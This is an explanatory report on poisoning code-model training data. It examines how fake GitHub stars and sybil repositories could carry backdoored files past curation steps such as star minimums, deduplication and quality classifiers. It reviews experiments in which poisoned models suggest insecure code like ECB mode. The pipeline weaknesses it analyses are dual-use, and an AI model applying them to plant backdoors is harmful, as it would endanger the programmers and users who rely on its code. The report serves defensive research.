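# Fake stars, sybil repositories and the gaming of quality filters for code training data

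## How public code becomes training data, and where an attacker could enter

Language models learn to write software largely from code published on the internet, above all on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing software where anyone can open an account and publish. Companies and research groups collect billions of these files, far more than people could read, so they sort them by machine. Data poisoning means publishing material intended to enter such a collection and change what a model learns from it. An attacker may use fake stars, which are bought or traded signs of approval that make a project look popular, or sybil repositories, which are copied or invented projects that one person publishes under many names. How well either tactic works depends on the steps between GitHub and the finished dataset.

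### Repositories, stars and forks

A GitHub repository holds a project's code, any other files and each file's revision history. A free account can have an unlimited number of public repositories, according to GitHub's *About repositories*. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported a total of 630 million projects and more than 180 million developers, who were creating more than 230 new repositories a minute. At that rate, ten thousand new repositories equal about 45 minutes of ordinary activity.

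A GitHub star is a public bookmark. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* says that users can star a project to find it again later and to show appreciation to its maintainer, and that many of GitHub's rankings depend on the number of stars. A star shows that an account clicked a button, but not whether the account's owner has read or run the code.

A fork is a new repository that shares its code with an existing one. People usually create forks to experiment without affecting the original. According to GitHub's *About forks*, the site shows the original's name under the fork's name. If someone instead downloads a project and uploads its files as a new repository, the copy has no such label and can pass for independent work.

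### From GitHub to a dataset

A curation pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw code into a training set. It starts with public repositories. *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial code, differs from the established code datasets, which all draw on public repositories alone. *The Stack v3* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, documents its pipeline in unusual detail. Nvidia and JetBrains both trained models on earlier versions of The Stack, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

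Building a training set begins with a list of repositories. Hugging Face took every GitHub repository that appears in GH Archive, a public log of activity on the site, and added every one known to Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) reports that Software Heritage holds more than 443 million repositories. A crawler, a program that downloads pages and files in bulk, then fetched a snapshot of each repository's latest state. It finished on 7 August 2025 with 224 million repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. The files in The Stack v2 had come from Software Heritage instead. The difference may matter a good deal for malicious code, because a crawler can fetch only what is on GitHub when it runs, while Software Heritage keeps copies that nobody can rewrite, possibly including code that GitHub has since taken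 down.

Hugging Face next checked licences by running a detection tool over files with names like LICENSE or README and applying each result to the files in the same part of the project. It discarded code under restrictive licences and kept permissively licensed code and code with no licence. This protects programmers' rights, but it doesn't show whether code is trustworthy, because publishers choose their own licence.

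Some builders then select whole repositories. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) requires at least 10 stars for the repositories its team crawled. The Stack v3 required five stars for forks but set no minimum for other repositories, and the sample rows on its page include practice projects with zero stars. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) selects by structure instead of popularity, keeping a repository when at least 20% of its code files import another file in the same project. Fake stars cannot affect this test, but publishers fully control the structure of their repositories.

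Heuristic filters apply fixed rules to individual files. The Stack v3 drops files with too few letters, very long lines, large blocks of encoded data or a marker showing that a program generated them. Projects reuse one another's rules, so anyone who has read one recipe knows a fair amount about several datasets. *MidTool* (2026) adapts the rules from StarCoder, an earlier open code model; *Common Corpus* (2025) reuses those of The Stack v2; and daVinci-LLM runs its files through the pipeline of OpenCoder, another open model.

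Programmers often copy each other's files, so builders also remove near-duplicates. Software groups files whose text mostly overlaps, and the builder keeps one or a few files from each group. Hugging Face keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars and uses forks, licence and age only to break ties. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps about half of each group and also ranks by stars first. Stars can therefore decide which of two nearly identical files a model is trained on, even in a pipeline with no star minimum.

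The remaining files may go through a quality classifier, a model trained to score files. Tu and colleagues had a language model label 50,000 files in each programming language, trained small classifiers on those labels, and ran the classifiers on every file. They mainly wanted files that contain algorithms, and presentation was a secondary condition. Their counts show roughly how much each stage removes.

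| Stage in UltraData-Code | What remained | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Repository list | about 192 million repositories | |
| First screening | about 7.8 billion files from 85 million repositories | 44% of repositories |
| Cleaning by file format | 7.11 billion files | 91% of files |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.98 billion files | 56% of files |
| Learned selection | files in 11 languages only | 12% of files in those languages |

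(The 56% also reflects some 472 million files that the screening had already marked for deletion.)

Finally, the builder decides how often the model will train on each part of the data. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, call this step mixing, and can give a source more weight by reading its files several times. In the main training phase of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the model trained on each file of curated real code three times and on synthetic code twice.

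The order of the stages varies between pipelines. *Seed-Coder* (2025) removes duplicates first and then applies quality filters, while Tu and colleagues clean the data first and remove duplicates later.

### Poisoned files and the attacker behind them

A poisoned file is one that somebody publishes so that a model trained on it will learn a behaviour the publisher wants. If that behaviour appears only when a particular input is present, it is a backdoor, and the input is its trigger.

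In *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), the trigger is an ordinary line of code that programmers would type anyway, not a secret password or odd string. Programs that encrypt data with a block cipher have to name a mode of operation. The outdated mode ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an observer can see where the data repeats. A poisoned model suggests ECB on the line where a programmer chooses a mode, and elsewhere behaves much as it did before.

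This report assumes an attacker who can publish code, create accounts, and use those accounts to star and fork repositories. The attacker cannot choose which files the builder picks, edit the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or see what users later type. Schuster and colleagues call this kind of attack data poisoning and distinguish it from model poisoning, where someone tampers with the weights directly. Data poisoning gives the attacker less control, but far more people are able to try it, since anyone who owns a repository in the training set can.

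Such an attacker can read the filters that open projects publish, but has to guess at those of commercial developers, who mostly keep theirs secret. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, including its size and origin. Nobody outside those companies can tell whether their filters are stricter than the published ones, and nearly all the public evidence concerns open pipelines.

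### Getting in, changing the model, doing harm

Published poisoned code makes a model dangerous only if three things are true. The files must reach the training set. They must be numerous and consistent enough to change the model's behaviour amid everything else it learns. And the changed behaviour must hurt someone, which in the encryption example requires a programmer to accept the suggestion and use the result without a reviewer catching it.

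Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect of poisoned files on a model, but they added the files to the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a real attacker could get them in. A malicious file can also enter a dataset and have little effect on the model. The following chapters are mainly about whether the content gets into the dataset.

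That can be put as a simple product. If an attacker publishes N files and the pipeline has k stages, then

planted files in the dataset = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is a pass rate: the share of files that get through that stage, counting only those that got through all the stages before it. The product of the pass rates is the inclusion probability, the chance that any one planted file ends up in the dataset.

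In a hypothetical example, an attacker publishes 10,000 files. GitHub removes most of the repositories before the crawl, leaving 1,000 files online. Of these, 500 are in repositories that the builder selects. Duplicate removal leaves 100, and 90 of those satisfy the file rules.

10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 90

The inclusion probability is 0.9%. If the builder goes over the code three times in training, those 90 files produce 270 encounters.

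Pass rates have been measured for some of these stages, though usually for ordinary code. For example, BigCode's *The Stack dedup* reports that only 137.36 million (62%) of the 220.92 million repository names collected for the first version of The Stack were public. The rate is probably lower for repositories that GitHub is actively trying to remove. For planted web comments, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) multiplies stage rates in the same way and gets an overall rate of 0.13%.

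The condition "counting only those that got through the stages before" is easy to forget, but it can change the total. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the repositories with the most stars pass selection, and that the builder also uses stars to decide which duplicate to keep. Planted files that reach duplicate removal would then pass it more often than planted files in general, perhaps at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2, which would double the total to 180. Someone who measured each stage separately on a fresh batch of files and multiplied the rates would miss this increase.

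Copies, by contrast, lower the pass rate. If the 500 files that pass selection were all versions of one text, a rule that keeps one file per group would leave at most one of them, for a pass rate of no more than 0.002. A stage's pass rate therefore depends on how the files were published.

The outcome can also vary widely around the average. If all 10,000 files are in one repository, they pass the first two stages together or not at all. With the same invented rates, there is a 5% chance that the repository is online and selected, in which case 1,800 files reach the dataset, and a 95% chance that none do. The mean is still 90, but if the files were spread over thousands of unrelated repositories, the number reaching the dataset would be close to 90 nearly every time.

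### Why a quality filter is not a security check

Dataset builders choose filters by training models and comparing their test scores. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on data with and without a given filter, tested it on eight sets of questions, and preferred whichever option maximised performance. The 2023 paper *The Stack* recommends removing near-duplicates because models were better at writing code afterwards. Tu and colleagues support their selection method with a gain of 7.8 percentage points on a set of Python exercises. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but none of these comparisons included files written to pass the filter by an attacker who knew the rules.

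A successful attack also wouldn't show up in the scores. Schuster and colleagues designed their poisoning to alter suggestions in a few chosen situations without changing overall accuracy. A model that recommends ECB to people encrypting data can solve just as many sorting and string-handling exercises as before, so comparing scores gives a builder no reason to prefer the filter that would have removed the poisoned code.

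Soldaini and colleagues use the word "quality" for such filters but object to it in a footnote, because the filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological" and the name suggests a judgement of worth that nobody has made. For code, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured directly how much individual samples helped a model on programming tasks. The useful samples differed from task to task, and also from those picked out by two common methods, scoring by a language model and scoring by how predictable a text is. If these scores are a doubtful guide even to usefulness, their intended purpose, there is little reason to expect them to track safety.

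UltraData-Code's classifier sorts files into seven roles, such as algorithm, web service, test and configuration, with a category for unsuitable material that covers generated, empty and repetitive files. It has no role for malicious or insecure code. A separate score for presentation lets through 92% of the Python files. A model trained on files chosen by that score alone scored 24.0 on the Python exercises, slightly below the 25.2 of a model trained on the unselected pool.

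Ordinary filters stop some bad files by accident. A rule against encoded data may remove malware that hides its payload in a long encoded string, and deduplication reduces a thousand copies of one file to a few. But the outdated encryption mode fits on one short, readable line that also appears in plenty of legitimate old code, so rules about line length or the proportion of letters won't catch it.

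Some pipelines include steps that resemble security checks. Hugging Face replaces passwords and keys with placeholders, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* drops repositories that expose server credentials. These steps protect the people who wrote the code from leaks but do little to protect the model's users. BigCode has done a limited search for malware. For version 1.2 of the first dataset, BigCode's *The Stack* lists the removal of "initially flagged malicious files (not exhaustive)". The published stages of The Stack v3 include no malware scan, and Hugging Face warns users that the dataset may contain malicious code.

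## The first code-poisoning experiments and what they assumed about popularity

The idea of faking popularity to get into a code dataset goes back to Schuster and colleagues, who presented a study of code completion at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. Their experiments showed that poisoned files can change what a completion tool suggests. They also argued briefly, without testing it, that fake stars could help get such files into the training data. Later researchers refined the experiments but mostly repeated the argument about stars.

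### Poisoning two completion models

Schuster and colleagues built two code-completion models, both of types then in commercial use. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. Pythia represents a program as a syntax tree and completes only attributes, such as method names. The other was GPT-2, an early language model with just over 100 million parameters. The team trained both on 2,800 popular Python repositories, and training took 12 to 15 hours on a single graphics card.

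The team tested three "baits", their word for the insecure completions that the attacker wants programmers to accept. The first was ECB, an outdated encryption mode. The second was SSLv3, an old version of the protocol that protects web connections, which lets someone who intercepts the traffic steal login details. The third was a low number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. Programmers already make these mistakes, so none of the suggestions would look strange.

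To make the poison, the researchers added a line containing the bait to each of at least 800 ordinary Python files per bait. In an untargeted attack, the model should suggest the bait to every user, whereas in a targeted attack it should do so only in one project's code, which it learns to recognise from text that recurs in that project's files.

In the paper's best-known result, the share of cases where ECB was the top suggestion in a targeted repository rose from 0% to 73%. That result comes from model poisoning, where the attacker retrains the finished model. An attacker who could only add files to the training data could target repositories much less precisely, as the GPT-2 results show.

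| Attack on GPT-2 | ECB as top suggestion | SSLv3 as top suggestion | Low round count as top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, model poisoning | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Untargeted, data poisoning | 100% | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| Targeted, model poisoning | 73.6% in the target, 0.3% elsewhere | 69.6% in the target, 0.8% elsewhere | 71.5% in the target, 0.1% elsewhere |
| Targeted, data poisoning | 49.5% in the target, 22.0% elsewhere | 46.3% in the target, 25.0% elsewhere | 37.7% in the target, 25.4% elsewhere |

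Before the attacks, these rates were all below 4%, so poisoned files alone were enough to change GPT-2's suggestions for everybody. When the attacker tried to target only one project, the bait also became the top suggestion in about a quarter of other projects' files, which makes discovery more likely. The poisoning did not hurt the model's ordinary suggestions. The correct attribute was among its top five 92.6% to 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the clean model.

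The results for Pythia were different. After untargeted data poisoning, ECB was never its top suggestion, but it was among the top five in 92% of test files, up from 73%. SSLv3 became the top suggestion in 39.5% of test files. The damage depended heavily on the model and the bait, even within one study.

### The remark about 600 stars

Schuster and colleagues observed that developers of completion models typically chose repositories by their stars, and that as few as 600 stars put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python. Any account can star any repository, so one person with enough accounts could supply those stars. The researchers considered forks, watchers and followers just as easy to fake, and pointed to websites that claimed to sell all of them.

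They did not try any of this, and they selected repositories by stars more strictly than the remark implies, taking only the 3,400 most-starred ones with usable files. A repository ranked 5,000th would have made that list only if about a third of those above it had no usable files.

The remark combines three claims: that stars are easy to buy, that bought stars put a repository on a dataset builder's list, and that the repository's files then survive the remaining steps. The first is now well supported, because researchers have since measured a large market in fake stars, which a later chapter describes. There was no evidence for the other two in 2020.

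The poisoned files came to 180,000 lines of code on average, and only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. A builder could hardly drop all repositories that large, since they held about 42% of the code in the corpus. A single one might still stand out, so Schuster and colleagues noted that the attacker could spread the files over several repositories, which would in effect be sybil repositories. But if the builder selects by stars, each repository needs its own 600, so an attacker who splits the poison across ten has to fake 6,000.

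### How later papers took over the assumption

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses the figure of 600 stars. In its attack scenario, someone uses sybil accounts to fake a repository's stars, forks, watchers and followers, while developers crawl popular repositories, "e.g., more than 600 stars". The earlier paper used 600 stars to describe a place in a ranking, but this one uses it as an example of how people choose training data.

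Li and colleagues altered 2% of the samples in existing benchmark datasets for three tasks (finding defects, recognising copied code and repairing bugs). The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time on average, but the experiments did not involve stars. The defect dataset comes from just two C projects, so no number of stars would have got a new repository into it. The attack also changed the samples' labels, for example from defective to not defective. Researchers who build a benchmark normally assign those labels, and someone who only publishes code has no control over them. The result fits another scenario in the same paper much better, in which the attacker distributes a tampered copy of a benchmark.

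Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, likewise assumed that attackers can inflate their repositories' popularity. Their corpus at least resembled one that fake stars might influence. They collected Python repositories from 2017 to 2022 with 100 or more stars and took the 1,000 most-starred from each quarter, about 24,000 in all. Since the period covers 24 quarters, nearly every quarter must have had at least 1,000 candidates. A repository therefore probably had to outrank others from its quarter as well as reach 100 stars, and the effective cutoff may have been well above 100.

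By the end of 2025 the assumption had become standard. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, published that December, lists manipulating stars and forks among the attacker's capabilities, along with publishing repositories and posting code on forums. The attacker can also avoid faking popularity by submitting poisoned code to an already popular project and hoping that its maintainers accept it.

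Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, were more cautious. They also wrote that an attacker can easily boost a repository's visibility with many accounts, but added that such methods take a lot of resources and give "no guarantee that dataset creators will collect the poisoned repositories". They expected a real attacker to poison only a very small share of the data, and criticised earlier studies for mostly poisoning more than 1% of it. In a dataset of 500,000 samples, 1% is 5,000.

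They therefore tested much smaller numbers of poisoned samples, on models that write short descriptions of what a piece of code does. Twenty poisoned samples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor. This makes an imperfect filter more worrying, because even a very low inclusion probability could let twenty samples through. The experiment did not measure that probability, since the researchers added the twenty samples to an existing dataset themselves.

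### TrojanPuzzle and the 80,000-file test

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) set up a test in *TrojanPuzzle* that much of the later work on code completion uses. They collected Python files from 18,310 public repositories and had 614,901 left after removing duplicates. They then drew a set of 80,000 files from this collection, 160 of them poisoned, and used it for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller collection. The model was CodeGen, which Salesforce had released in several sizes. Most of the experiments used the 350-million-parameter version.

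In the TrojanPuzzle attack, a model learns to suggest a piece of insecure code that no poisoned file contains in full. Researchers tested the model on 40 unfinished programs for each of four kinds of vulnerability, and counted the attack as successful on a program if at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code. TrojanPuzzle succeeded for 20.42% of the programs, and the older method of Schuster and colleagues, which doesn't try to hide the insecure code, succeeded for 41.88%. Both attacks had a real effect, since the unpoisoned model produced the insecure code for an average of under 4% of the programs (12.5% for one vulnerability, 2.5% for another and none for the remaining two).

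More training did not strengthen the attacks. For one vulnerability, TrojanPuzzle's success rate was 52.5% after two passes through the data and 17.5% after ten. The attacks also did worst on the vulnerability whose insecure code is rarest in ordinary repositories. The researchers had found only seven examples of that code in their collection, and suspected that the model had been trained on too little of it beforehand for the poisoning to work well.

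Yan and colleagues copied this setup, again with 160 poisoned files among 80,000 and the 350-million-parameter CodeGen. In one of their tests, the model made at least one insecure suggestion for 21 to 25 of 40 unfinished programs when the trigger was present, depending on the variant of the attack, and for only one program without it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing backdoored suggestions to their source, still uses this test. It takes its clean files from a corpus built the same way and attacks CodeGen.

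### Where the poison entered

The experiments differ in many respects, but in each of them the poison joined the data after the selection was over.

| Work | Source of the clean data | Poisoned material | When the researchers added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | 3,400 most-starred repositories with usable files | at least 800 files per bait | after selection by stars |
| Li and colleagues | published benchmarks | 2% of samples | after other researchers had built the benchmarks |
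| Aghakhani and colleagues | 18,310 Python repositories | 160 of 80,000 files | after duplicate removal |
| Yan and colleagues | about 24,000 repositories with 100 or more stars | 160 of 80,000 files | after selection by stars, duplicate removal and length limits |
| Wang and colleagues | a published dataset of functions and their descriptions | as few as 20 of 454,451 samples | after other researchers had built the dataset |

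The researchers in effect set every pass rate in the previous chapter's formula to 1, which is reasonable for studying how a model reacts to poison. Several teams also ran security scanners or statistical detectors over the poisoned files, but these tools differ from a dataset builder's quality filters.

Removing near-duplicates would probably have changed the results most. In the *TrojanPuzzle* experiments, the 160 poisoned files were 16 versions each of only 10 base files, so keeping one file from each group of near-copies would leave about 10. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter could catch their files but argue that an attacker could get round it. They tested neither the filter nor the workaround. A later chapter covers a test of filters on such files. The copying was partly for experimental convenience, since the team gave the simpler attacks 16 copies only to keep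 the comparison fair. A real attacker might well use more varied files.

Duplicate removal would make star counts matter again for the original attack. Schuster and colleagues made their poisoned files by adding lines to files from the same 2,800 repositories that supplied the clean training data, so each poisoned file had a near-duplicate in a highly starred project. A pipeline like The Stack v3's, which keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, would usually keep the clean original and drop the poisoned version, unless the attacker had bought more stars than the original project had earned. The researchers reused those repositories for convenience, and the attack doesn't require it.

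The experiments also used far less data than a real training corpus contains. In a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files, 160 poisoned ones make up 0.2%. UltraData-Code still had 3.98 billion files after near-duplicate removal, and 0.2% of that is about 8 million. This comparison probably makes the attack look harder than it is, because the number of poisoned files seems to matter more than their share. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set and kept the same 160 poisoned files, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell only from 20.42% to 20.0%. Experiments with 250 planted documents, which a later chapter covers, also suggest that the number matters more. But 160,000 files is still far fewer than billions, and training settings matter too. On one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, poisoning 0.05% of the samples worked more than 30% of the time when the model learned from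 one sample at a time, but never when it learned from larger batches.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are small and old by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in the *TrojanPuzzle* experiments had 2.7 billion parameters. The attacks worked slightly less well on that model than on the 350-million-parameter version. The older method fell from 41.88% to 35.42% and TrojanPuzzle from 20.42% to 18.54%, but two sizes of one model family are too few to show a trend.

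In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used much larger models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Their trigger is the formatting style of a programmer's code. They chose it because earlier backdoors, in their view, depended on special phrases that an attacker can rarely count on other people to write. With the trigger present, a poisoned 32-billion-parameter model wrote code with one class of vulnerability up to 95% of the time, and its scores on standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

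This is good evidence that a modern code model can carry a backdoor without obvious damage to its other abilities. However, the attack is model poisoning. The attacker fine-tunes an open model on roughly 14,000 to 33,000 prepared samples per type of vulnerability, then publishes the result for others to download. Tran and colleagues' attacker therefore fully controls the fine-tuning data, unlike someone who only publishes repositories and buys stars for them.

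## SantaCoder and the use of GitHub stars to select code

Fake stars can help a poisoned file get into a dataset only if the dataset's builder takes stars into account. Schuster and colleagues assumed in 2020 that builders did, which was a fair description of common practice at the time. Two years later BigCode, an open research collaboration that builds code datasets and models, tested whether stars are a good guide to training data. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *SantaCoder: Don't reach for the stars!* that a model trained only on code from repositories with at least five stars wrote worse programs than a model trained without that limit. Some builders have still set star minimums since then, and stars can also affect a dataset in less visible ways.

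### The five-star test

After removing near-duplicates, personal data and files with very long lines, the team had 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files from The Stack. It trained a baseline model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of these files, then four more models of the same design, each on the files that remained after one additional filter. This is an ablation, a comparison of runs that differ in a single choice.

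The star filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, because the team believed that fewer would not indicate popularity. A second filter dropped files with too few or too many comments, a third applied a stricter test for near-duplicates, and a fourth dropped files whose text breaks into unusually many tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads.

The star filter removed 65% of the Python code, 67% of the Java and 75% of the JavaScript, far more than the other filters did. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the minimum from five stars to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data, so most of the code that passed the five-star minimum would also have passed the ten-star one.

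The team tested the models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming problems with hidden tests, and on versions of both translated into Java and JavaScript. The scores below estimate how many problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. The team also tested whether the models could exactly reproduce a line removed from a working solution.

| Training data | Volume | HumanEval (Java / JavaScript / Python) | MBPP (same order) | Missing line (same order) |
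|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 268 GB | 35% / 33% / 36% | 54% / 64% / 67% | 64% / 61% / 42% |
| Five stars or more | 83 GB | 30% / 30% / 31% | 49% / 59% / 63% | 54% / 57% / 37% |
| Comment filter | 216 GB | 35% / 35% / 38% | 52% / 65% / 69% | 62% / 59% / 44% |
| Stricter duplicate removal | 216 GB | 38% / 37% / 37% | 55% / 66% / 71% | 66% / 57% / 45% |
| Token filter | 254 GB | 35% / 35% / 36% | 53% / 65% / 68% | 67% / 65% / 45% |

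In every language, the star filter lowered the model's score on the programming problems by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the model came last of the five. It also came last when the team counted only 1 or 10 attempts. On the JavaScript version of HumanEval, its success rate on a single attempt was 8%, against 12% for the baseline. It was also the worst at filling in missing lines, except in JavaScript, where it tied with the model trained after stricter duplicate removal.

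The exception was a test of writing short descriptions of Python functions, in which the star-filtered model scored 18.04 for overlap with the human-written text and the baseline scored 17.67. Ben Allal and colleagues attributed the higher score to the larger share of Python in the star-filtered data, which was 32%, compared with about 28% in the baseline's. Despite the extra Python, the star-filtered model did worse than the baseline at writing Python code.

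For the final SantaCoder model, the team combined the comment filter with stricter duplicate removal and left the star filter out.

### Why popular code might teach a model less

The star filter left less code to train on and, Ben Allal and colleagues concluded, also lowered its quality. All five models trained on 118 billion tokens, regardless of the size of their datasets, so the star-filtered model trained on each of its files about 3.2 times as often as the baseline model did. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text. Ben Allal and colleagues thought this was an incomplete explanation for the star-filtered model's weaker results, because it fell behind on HumanEval early in training, when neither model can have repeated much of its data.

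The argument is reasonable, but the paper reports no model trained on a random 83 GB of the same files, which would have tested it directly. The paper also reports only one training run for each filter. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a drop of 3 to 5 points is five to eight problems, and one such difference could be chance. A drop in all three languages, on both sets of problems and at every number of attempts is much harder to dismiss, although these scores all come from the same model and so are not independent.

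The paper does not explain in detail why popular code would be worse. One possibility is that stars measure interest in a project rather than the quality of its files. People star a library because it is useful to them, and the star counts equally for its core algorithm, its configuration files and its oldest test. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write short, self-contained functions. Such code is common in course exercises, puzzle solutions and small personal scripts, which few people star.

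Wei, Han and Samdani (2024) provide some support for this in *Arctic-SnowCoder*. They compared four classifiers for selecting code, measuring how well each could tell solutions to benchmark problems from random code and then training a model on the files it ranked highest. The better a classifier recognised benchmark solutions, the better the resulting model generally did on that benchmark. They concluded that high-quality data is essentially data that resembles the tasks a model will face.

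If that is right, SantaCoder shows only that popular repositories are a poor source for one kind of task, since its tests covered just short functions, single lines and descriptions. Code from popular repositories might better suit coding agents, which carry out whole software tasks by themselves and have to find their way around large projects with many contributors.

### Who selects by stars

Ben Allal and colleagues called their result surprising because earlier teams had used stars as a sign of quality. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), for example, trained PolyCoder, an open model, on 12 programming languages. For each language, they downloaded the most popular repositories with at least 50 stars, up to about 25,000. Their paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, also reports that the Pile, a large public collection of text and code from 2020, took its code from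 repositories with more than 100 stars.

The limit of 25,000 repositories per language made the PolyCoder rule stricter for some languages than for others. Python and JavaScript both reached the limit, so a repository in either language probably had to outrank others as well as have 50 stars. Scala had only 1,497 repositories, which suggests that 50 stars were enough there. An attacker using fake stars would have found it easier to get code into the dataset in a less common language, but would have reached fewer programmers.

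Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, searched for Java repositories with at least 10 stars, 100 commits (saved changes) and 10 contributors, hoping to avoid toy projects. They sorted the results by stars, downloaded the top 6,000, and dropped the nearly half that had never published a release, leaving 3,175. The conditions other than stars offer less protection than they seem to, because publishers control their own commits and releases, and someone with many accounts can invent contributors. A cap of 1,500 functions per repository, meant to stop very large projects from dominating, would have limited an attack more.

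Dolma, the corpus of Soldaini and colleagues, shows how a star rule can stay in use despite evidence against it. They took its code from The Stack and dropped repositories with few or no stars, a rule they credited to the pipeline of StarCoder, BigCode's next model after SantaCoder. Adding the StarCoder rules to an older set improved their test results. But those rules also dropped files with too few or too many comments and web pages with little code, and Soldaini and colleagues reported only the combined effect. SantaCoder's comment filter had brought small gains on most of its programming tests, so the comment rule could have produced the gain in Dolma even if the star rule did harm.

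StarCoder's training data evidently included unpopular code. According to *StarCoder* (2023), the team labelled some files with their repository's star count, and one label was for repositories with no stars.

Pipelines from 2026 still differ on whether to filter by stars. daVinci-LLM sets a minimum, and The Stack v3 mostly does not. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, which describes how Nvidia prepares models to work as coding agents, applies a minimum to only some of its data. Its collection of whole repositories depends on links between files, but its largest source has a minimum of ten stars. That source consists of 12.1 million pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can discuss and accept, and it supplies 41% of the tokens in this stage of training. A smaller set of edits and file histories, drawn from the same collection, adds another 3%.

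Ten fake stars could therefore get a repository past the star minimum for more than two fifths of a coding agent's training mixture, but the repository would also need accepted pull requests. Nvidia's team removes failed, oversized and automatically generated changes, and uses a language model to check that each pull request matches any bug report or request linked to it. These checks test for coherence, so a coherent change that introduces a vulnerability could pass them. The paper lists ablations of the learning rate, the share of older training data and several other choices, but not of the star minimum.

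| Dataset or study | Year | How it uses stars to select repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | 2020 | the 3,400 most-starred with usable files |
| The Pile | 2020 | more than 100 |
| Ciniselli and colleagues | 2021 | at least 10, then the 6,000 most-starred |
| Xu and colleagues (PolyCoder) | 2022 | at least 50, up to about 25,000 repositories per language |
| Ben Allal and colleagues (SantaCoder) | 2023 | at least 5 in one test, no minimum for the final model |
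| Soldaini and colleagues (Dolma) | 2024 | drops repositories with few or no stars |
| Yan and colleagues | 2024 | at least 100, then the 1,000 most-starred from each quarter |
| daVinci-LLM | 2026 | at least 10 for repositories its team crawled |
| The Stack v3 | 2026 | at least 5 for forks, no minimum for others |
| *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* | 2026 | at least 10 for pull requests, no star rule for whole repositories |

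Old choices about training data also affect new models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on a subset of the StarCoder data from 2023. Buying stars today cannot change that subset, but anything included in 2023 can still be used to train a model three years later.

### What a false star count would change

A simple minimum is the easiest rule to cheat, because an attacker needs only enough fake stars to reach it. If the minimum is five or ten stars, a handful of accounts is enough. The filter can also help the attacker by removing most of the honest code. SantaCoder's star-filtered model trained on each remaining file about 3.2 times as often, and it would have done the same with a poisoned file that had five fake stars.

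Without the minimum, the same file would have needed no stars. Dropping a star rule therefore makes fake stars useless but doesn't keep poisoned code out. Whether the rule helps an attacker depends on what share of the planted repositories can get enough stars. An attacker who can fake enough stars for all of them benefits because the rule removes other files that would compete with theirs. If the attacker can do this for fewer than about a third, the extra repetition of the remaining files doesn't make up for the planted files lost to the rule.

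Ranking is harder to cheat than a fixed star threshold because the number of stars needed to reach the top 6,000 or 25,000 changes as other projects gain stars, so an attacker cannot know it in advance. Each planted repository that makes the cutoff also displaces a genuine one.

The Stack v3 and UltraData-Code use stars to choose which of several near-identical files to keep, so an altered copy of a file from a famous project will usually lose to the original. But more than 40% of the files in SantaCoder's data came from repositories with no stars, and an altered copy of such a file would need only one fake star to replace the original in the dataset. A file with no near-duplicates gains nothing from stars at this step.

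Builders could also train a model more often on code from popular repositories. Fake stars would be most valuable under such a rule, because each additional star could increase the repetition, with no threshold above which extra stars stop mattering. However, the documented weights depend on other factors. *StarCoder* sampled each programming language roughly in proportion to its volume and limited only a few data formats. Nvidia raised Python from 23.5% to 31% of its repository data and lowered the share of three less common languages.

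StarCoder used stars more unusually, as a label shown to the model. The team put the repository name, file name and number of stars in front of the code, each with a probability of 20%, and sorted the star counts into five ranges, from zero to more than 1,000, so that the model would not learn exact numbers. A false count would have mislabelled a file without affecting whether it entered the dataset. In theory, a model that repeatedly saw insecure code labelled as very popular could learn to associate high star counts with insecure code. This would mainly affect people who add a high star count to their prompts in the hope of getting better code. BigCode seems to have dropped the label since. The special markers listed in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) include one for the repository name but none for stars, which StarCoder had.

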